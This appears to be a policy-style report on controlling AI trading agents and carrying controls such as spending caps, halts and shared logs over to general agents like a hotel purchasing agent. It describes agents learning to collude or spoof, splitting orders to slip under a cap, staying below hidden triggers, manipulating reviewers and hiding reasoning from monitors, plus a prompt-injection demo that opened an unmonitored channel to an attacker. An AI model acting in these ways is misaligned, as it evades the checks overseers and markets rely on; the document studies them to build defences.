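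The researchers then put hundreds of agents that decided like these models into a simulated market. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a crash in every run because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived at nearly the same time. In a separate test with no false news, adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell increased the drop in a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent.

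The five-minute trading pause for individual US stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs. This may be because a pause normally requires 15 seconds in a limit state, so a fall that reverses sooner would not trigger one. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the language model prevented both effects.

The figure of 400 agents doesn't apply to a real stock, because the damage depends on how much of the stock the agents own. Real investors also use different models and instructions, and may not all see a false headline at once. Halting the agents worked because they were selling, but halting agents that supply bids could make a fall worse, as firms' pauses did in May 2010.

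Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, although one popular design, TradingAgents, takes more than four minutes per decision. None describes both checking where a piece of news came from and confirming it with another source. Seven of the projects had published code, but none of it enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model.

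The missing limits are less alarming because none of the published code could send an order to a market either. Anyone who connected it to a US exchange would have to go through a broker, which must run its own checks. But the most popular design has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, so people may well copy it without adding limits.

### Which controls still work

Pre-trade controls and kill switches still work on a learning program because they don't depend on how it chose an order. FMSB stresses that these controls are separate from the AI, and warns that the situation would change if firms put AI in charge of the controls too.

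These limits only stop a program from trading too much, however, so they don't catch the colluding speculators, who trade too little. Each buys 3,000 shares instead of 4,000, which makes it even less likely to exceed a size cap. An exposure limit may not stop a herd of sellers either, because an agent that sells shares it already owns reduces its exposure. If 400 agents each sell $250,000 of the same stock, they place $100 million of sell orders, though no customer's trade is unusually large. Only a limit on the whole market, such as a trading pause, responds to the total.

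Losses can spread between funds with similar strategies even without AI. Aldridge and Krawciw recount that in August 2007, forced selling by one or more large funds caused losses at many others that used similar strategies but had no formal connection. If traders use the same language models, more of them could adopt the same strategy without knowing it.

Testing before release loses value if a program keeps changing. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund that deployed a news-trading model 18 months ago and has retrained it every month. The fund may now be running the eighteenth successor to the model it tested. The model also depends on another company's language model, which that company can update without breaking any part of the fund's system.

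FMSB proposes checking that outputs are reproducible and continually measuring their accuracy. This works well for a price forecast, which the fund can compare with the actual price, but less well for a whole trading strategy, which has no correct answer to compare with. A strategy's profits aren't a sufficient test, because good profits don't rule out collusion.

Aldridge and Krawciw propose an alarm that tracks how strongly a live program's decisions depend on cost information and compares this with the level when the program was last validated. They have tried it only on synthetic data. They also report that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI said they had a formal policy for governing it. Their finding that 88 percent of finance professionals had no working governance framework for AI agents deserves little weight because it comes from a self-selected LinkedIn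 poll.

Intent also becomes harder to review. Sarao's e-mails helped show that he meant to cancel his orders. FMSB accepts that an agent rewarded for good execution could discover spoofing by itself, because placing and cancelling large orders gets better prices. Surveillance software could still detect the pattern, since the order records would look much the same, but investigators would have to ask what the designers knew and whether they had tried to prevent the spoofing.

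Learned collusion is harder to deal with because even the pattern of trades may look innocent. A trader who buys 3,000 shares instead of 4,000 may just be careful. Goldstein suggests that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms. A rule based only on effects would have to avoid punishing firms for ordinary caution, and nobody seems to have worked out how to do that.

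### What regulators say

Breeden said that existing rules were written without autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a person in the loop for all their actions was unlikely to be realistic. In algorithmic trading, this became unrealistic decades ago because the algorithms trade too fast for a person to review each order. Speed is less of an obstacle with current language-model agents. TradingAgents takes four minutes to decide on an order, and a person could read the order in much less time.

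The number of decisions is a bigger obstacle. If Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts each made two trades a day, and each review took a minute, the broker would need about 770 people reviewing trades for the whole trading session. Customers could approve their own agents' trades instead, but many use an agent to avoid that work, and they could easily start clicking "approve" out of habit.

Breeden also asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question, not a proposal. Existing circuit breakers respond to falling prices regardless of the cause, so an AI version would be most useful if it could act earlier or stop only the AI agents. To stop only the agents, regulators would need to know which orders came from them.

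FMSB argues that current rules are enough for now and sees no clear need for separate AI regulation. It reasons that the rules on models and algorithmic trading apply whatever the technology, and that AI in trading still works inside systems that people supervise. This is persuasive for a volume forecast inside a VWAP algorithm. But FMSB's members would bear the cost of new rules, and FMSB itself says it would be difficult to judge whether testing and controls were adequate for agents as independent as its two bond dealers.

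UK authorities have mostly taken a similar position. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey wrote in September 2026 that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" had to come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. In October the FCA told Parliament that it was not asking for new powers over AI.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about this for longer. In May 2024 he said that "deep trading agents" might collude or worsen volatility, and that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents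 could also threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

That month, the committee as a whole said that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, and that safeguards should grow as firms give agents more authority. It noted that agents could cause trouble together even if each one worked as intended, Business Quarter reports.

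US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November about herding, collusion and manipulation by self-learning algorithms, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee had sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents on brokerage platforms, including whether the agents herd. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, goes a little further than the UK authorities. In *AI in Capital Markets*, it asks whether regulators should have more ways to act when interactions between models disrupt a market, a case that rules aimed at single firms may not cover.

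The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. These reports could supply some of the evidence from real markets that the debate still lacks. They would be more useful for faults than for learned collusion, because a firm whose program profits from collusion may not realise it has anything to report.

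## What carries over to general AI agents

Outside finance, companies use AI agents to write software, answer customers and buy supplies. Some people working out how to supervise these agents have borrowed from trading, where firms long ago stopped reviewing each decision. Spending limits carry over fairly well, but halts and cancellations are harder to copy because they depend on features of financial markets that most other work lacks.

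### Proposals borrowed from trading

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that writers on AI often confuse control with oversight. They define control as acting in advance or in real time, a definition that covers order limits and trading halts but not surveillance of past trades. Most of the ideas AI researchers have taken from trading are kinds of control.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind offer the fullest set of proposals in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They consider a future in which many specialised agents sell services to one another and can together do things that none could do alone. They want these agents to trade in a separate market with monitored connections to the outside world and circuit breakers that respond in stages. A rapid rise in transactions between agents might trigger the breakers, as might one group of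 agents taking over a large share of some resource. The mildest response would be to raise transaction costs or limit how often particular agents could act. The strongest would be to pause all but essential activity until overseers had worked out what was wrong.

A stock exchange can halt trading when an index such as the S&P 500 falls, but a general market for agents has no comparable single measure. The number of transactions is a poor substitute while use is growing. If transactions doubled every month, they would reach five times their starting level in about ten weeks. A trigger set at that level would halt a healthy market, much as the Dow's outdated 350-point threshold did in October 1997.

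A full pause could also do more damage than it does in finance. Stock markets close at night and at weekends, so investors are used to waiting. If hospitals' agents ordered medicines through the agent market, someone would have to decide beforehand which orders were essential and should continue during a pause.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a financial transaction tax. An agent can send messages at almost no cost, so it might flood others with offers until one accepts. A tax of, say, one cent a message would add five cents to the cost of asking five suppliers for quotes, but $1,000 to the cost of making 100,000 offers. They accept that such a tax would have its own risks.

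In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider what could happen if many households use agents to find the cheapest energy or insurance. A small price cut could make all the agents switch to the same company. That company might then raise its price, and the agents would all leave for the next one. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect, and monitoring all the agents together, with pauses or rate limits when too many act alike.

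If 60,000 agents choose the same energy company on Monday and a delay makes every switch take effect a week later, all 60,000 customers still arrive together, but the company has time to prepare or change its price, and the agents can reconsider. Spreading the switches evenly over 30 days would limit them to 2,000 a day, which addresses the crowding more directly. Monitoring requires someone who can see all the switches. An exchange sees every order that reaches it, but households' agents may deal with each energy company separately.

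Both groups want to hide monitoring details from the agents so that the agents can't learn to stay just below a trigger. US stock markets, by contrast, publish their thresholds. In May 2010, uncertainty about which trades the exchanges would cancel drove buyers away, so secrecy could make honest participants as well as dishonest ones more cautious.

### Can built-in limits replace human checks?

*Illusion of Control* makes the broadest claim, that people are too slow to supervise AI-driven markets and that built-in limits should mostly replace human checks. It proposes circuit breakers, constraints approved in advance, and agents that monitor themselves and refer only ambiguous cases to people. Its historical evidence includes Knight Capital and the 2010 Flash Crash.

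Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to disconnect the router, so the firm's collapse is better evidence for automatic limits than for the claim that humans are too slow. Self-monitoring is the weakest part of the proposal because the agent would be checking itself, whereas a broker's controls are separate from the trading program. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may also misjudge which cases are ambiguous.

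Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that someone has to specify a kill switch's triggers in advance. Agents often work in new situations, where nobody can do this. The objection is strong against triggers for particular faults, but weaker against general limits. Nobody at Knight had foreseen the reused flag, yet a limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. A cap on an agent's spending, or on its actions per hour, can work in the same way. Reid and colleagues include caps like these but warn that the thresholds are hard to choose. A cap also fails when the harm doesn't affect the quantity it limits. A person can then still press the switch for a reason nobody wrote down, if they notice the problem in time.

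*The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint, also starts from the limit on how much people can review, but it recommends using less AI where mistakes would do serious harm. That seems the better answer when no built-in limit can contain the harm. A company can cap an agent's monthly spending, but there is no similar cap on the harm from one wrong dose of a drug.

### A purchasing agent with 40 helpers

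A hotel group might give an AI agent $400,000 a month to buy supplies for its 40 hotels. The agent would start another agent for each hotel to check the stock, ask suppliers for quotes and place orders. The group could adapt four controls from trading.

| Trading control | Rule for the hotel group |
|---|---|
| Order-size cap | An agent needs a person's approval for any order above $5,000. |
| Exposure limit | The agents together can commit no more than $400,000 a month. |
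| Halt | A manager can stop every agent and block new orders. |
| Cancelled trade | Either side can cancel an order within 24 hours. |

The size cap works well against simple slips. If an agent orders 4,000 towels at $8 each instead of 400, the order comes to $32,000 and the cap blocks it. But an agent that needs $24,000 of ovens could get past the cap by placing five orders of $4,800 each. It might split the purchase simply because a larger order had failed and smaller ones had gone through. Adding up each hotel's orders from the same supplier over a week would catch this.

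The cap also has to apply to the total cost of a commitment. A three-year maintenance contract at $900 a month costs $32,400, but a check on the first invoice would count only $900. This problem doesn't arise with a share order, because its price and quantity give its full cost.

The group should count each order toward the exposure limit as soon as an agent sends it, as a careful broker does. Otherwise, with $20,000 left in the budget, ten agents could each check the balance and order $5,000 of goods before any supplier replied, overspending by $30,000 in total. The group's payment system can prevent this by reserving the money before an order goes out.

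The system also needs to look up the current limit before each purchase. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on computer servers. During several days of negotiation, someone realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Trading firms avoid this mistake by checking every order against the current limits, and a purchasing system can do the same.

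An agent can spend badly even within its budget. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. A later version, with a second agent as "CEO", did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A spending limit would cap losses like these but wouldn't make the purchases sensible. The second agent's mixed record is also a reason not to rely on the hotel group's main agent to enforce the limits on its 40 helpers.

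Halting the main agent could leave the other 40 running. Reid and colleagues suggest that each agent should pass a stop signal to any agents it has started. In case the signal fails, they would also give every agent a time limit and cap how many can run at once. If each hotel's agent can place two orders an hour of up to $500 each and shuts down after an hour, 40 stray agents can spend at most another $40,000. But the hotel group can't stop a supplier's agent, even if it is acting on a request from one of the group's own agents.

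The right to cancel works best for ordinary goods that haven't left the warehouse. If a supplier has already embroidered $30,000 of towels with the hotels' name and could resell them for only $6,000, cancelling the order would cost someone $24,000. By contrast, when an exchange cancels a trade, the seller gets back shares identical to the ones sold, though their price may have changed. The hotel group and its suppliers could agree that no work starts for 24 hours, but then urgent orders would have to wait too.

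### Harm without a price

Trading limits count money or shares, which a firm can add up across all its programs. Some of the harm an AI agent can do is harder to total. A hotel's agent might send a supplier the names of guests and the dates of their stays while arranging personalised gifts. Sending this information costs nothing, so it doesn't count towards a spending limit. The hotel could count the records that leave the company, but a single note about a guest's illness might matter more than 10,000 room numbers.

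For harm of this kind, controlling what the agent can see is more useful than a numerical limit. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work only with placeholders, such as a customer code in place of a name. A separate program inserts the real value if the recipient is allowed to have it, so the agent never handles the name. Money limits miss some harms in trading too, since Sarao's false offers and the simulated speculators' collusion could both stay within a firm's limits.

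### Promises that bypass the gate

A share order has standard fields, such as the stock, the quantity and the price, and must pass through a broker's system before it reaches the exchange. An AI purchasing agent, however, can make a commitment through a web form, an e-mail or a chat. If it writes to a supplier that "we'll take the rest next month", it may have promised to buy goods without filling in any field that a computer could check.

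The hotel group can still send all its payments through one system, and card companies have begun to build something similar. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. But a payment check may come after the agent has made the promise. Standard forms help, though Reid and colleagues point out that two companies' agents can interpret a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently.

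Outsiders may also get an agent to communicate through channels that its owner doesn't monitor. In a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, hidden instructions made an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages through it from an attacker's program. A company can reduce this risk by letting its agents connect only to approved services. This restriction takes away some of a general agent's flexibility, but can make it much more like a trading program in this respect.

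### Where an agent can safely stop

After using a kill switch, a trading firm may still have unwanted shares or an unfinished hedge, but it can usually list what it owns and work out what that is worth. An agent's half-finished work can be harder to assess. Suppose a manager stops the hotel group's agent after it has cancelled the old laundry contract but before it signs the new one. The agent spends no more money, but the hotels have no clean sheets on Friday.

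Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or a similar way to halt them "in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume that stopping an agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover a purchasing agent, since buying supplies is unlikely to count as high-risk. Lawmakers have also delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

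The hotel group can create a safe state for the laundry by having the agent sign the new contract before it cancels the old one. The group might pay two laundries for a week, but a manager could stop the agent at any point without leaving the hotels short of sheets. This works for routine jobs whose steps someone can put in order beforehand, but it is much less useful when the agent has to work out the steps itself.

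### Undoing what an agent has done

Inside a company, a general agent's actions may be easier to reverse than a trade. Knight couldn't undo most of its trades. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2 six safeguards*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, advises companies to build in a way to stop an agent and reverse its actions, and to keep backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't reach. If the purchasing agent deletes the list of suppliers, restoring last night's copy loses at most a day's changes.

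An action is much harder to reverse once it affects another organisation. Reid and colleagues note that the first organisation then needs the other's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the courts, and these work far more slowly than agents. Even a cooperative supplier can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a guest list. So the hotel group could reasonably give its agents plenty of freedom when they work in its own stock records, and much less when they write to anyone outside.

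### When nobody can list the possible actions

A trading program can do only a few things with an order, such as send, change or cancel it. A general agent may be able to write and run code, open accounts or start other agents. According to Reid and colleagues, many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve a system if they can't list everything it might do. Companies usually respond by restricting what the agent can do.

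If the hotel group let its agents order only 500 listed products from 30 approved suppliers, its controls would work almost as well as a broker's. But the agents couldn't find a cheaper supplier that nobody had thought of, which may have been one reason for using them. Restricting each agent separately may also not be enough, because agents can combine their abilities. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and the agent in charge writes a financial report that none of them could have produced alone.

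### A firm that answers for the losses

A US broker has to register with the SEC, and regulators can fine it or take away its right to trade. The hotel group needs no licence to run a purchasing agent and doesn't have to show anyone the agent's limits. It still has a good reason to set limits, because it pays for the agent's bad purchases. That incentive is weaker when the loss falls on someone else, such as a guest whose data the agent has leaked.

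It can also be unclear which company is responsible for oversight, since one firm may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third deployed it. Gardhouse and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, but as giving the company that uses the system no clear duty to set up complicated oversight measures. The SEC avoided most of this problem by making the broker responsible for the controls even when it bought the software from someone else.

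Some financial regulators want to keep responsibility in one place for AI too. In Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, they warn that checking individual outputs is inadequate and that firms must make someone responsible for the whole process. Otherwise the blame may fall on whoever clicked "approve". *The Supervision Paradox* calls a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control a "moral crumple zone". In the hotel group, a manager who can change the limits and shut the agents down would be a fairer person to hold responsible.

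Outsiders need to know whose agent they are dealing with before they can hold anyone responsible. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying each agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner and requiring agents to put down a deposit before important tasks. A $10,000 deposit could cover a botched $8,000 order, but not a leak of a million guests' records.

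Careful companies may also lose business to careless ones, because safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive. Brokers had the same problem until the SEC made them all check their customers' orders. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let an agent charge more. This could work if customers care about the risk, but they have little reason to pay extra when an accident would mostly hurt other people.

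### Records that someone else keeps

Investigators could reconstruct Sarao's trading because the exchange had its own record of every order. The main record of what the hotel group's agents did is likely to be the group's own. If its log showed that an agent asked for a quote and the supplier's log showed that the agent placed an order, no third party would have a record to check them against.

Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each company signs the entries for its own agents. The company can't later deny having recorded an event, though its signature doesn't prove that the event happened. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar log in which every entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one.

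An online marketplace could keep such a log for the deals that agents make there. For deals made by e-mail, someone would have to persuade companies to take part, and those companies may not want competitors or suppliers to see how they negotiate. Even a complete log may not identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can come from many individually reasonable actions, and the disputes over the Flash Crash show how long people can argue about the cause even with detailed records.

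### Most purchases can wait

General agents are in some ways easier to supervise than trading programs. A hotel's order for towels, for example, can usually wait until the afternoon. If a group of 40 hotels places 15 orders a day per hotel, there are 600 to review. At two minutes each, this takes 20 hours, a full day's work for two and a half people. Reviewing only the 30 orders that are unusually large or go to a new supplier takes one hour.

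The hotel group can also slow its agents so that reviewers can keep up. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing less important agents when the queue gets too long. A market maker that did this would lose money on its outdated quotes, but the hotel group would only get its towels a day later. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the delay does make an agent less useful, especially if people have to approve everything.

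Having enough time doesn't guarantee careful reviews. The Citigroup trader could have taken longer to read the warnings and clicked through them anyway. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. If the hotel group plants 20 bad orders in a month and its reviewers stop 12, they probably miss many of the real ones too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it. A test with ordinary mistakes wouldn't reveal that.

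### Explanations in plain words

A language-model agent can also describe its plan before it acts, whereas a conventional trading program sends an order without giving a reason. The agent might write that it wants to change laundries because the new one is 8 percent cheaper and can start on Monday. A manager can check this against the two quotes and may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the new laundry lost a hotel's sheets last year.

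However, the explanation may not be the real reason. Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it follows, but they still consider that reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. They also warn developers not to train the agent on the results of monitoring its reasoning, because the agent might learn to hide its plans instead of changing them.

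A stated plan is still useful if someone checks it against what the agent does. If a hotel's agent says it will buy 400 towels and then orders 4,000, a computer can block the order without knowing which number the agent intended. The hotel manager also needs to check the plan against the stock records, because an agent that has misread them may plan to buy 4,000 towels and then order that many.
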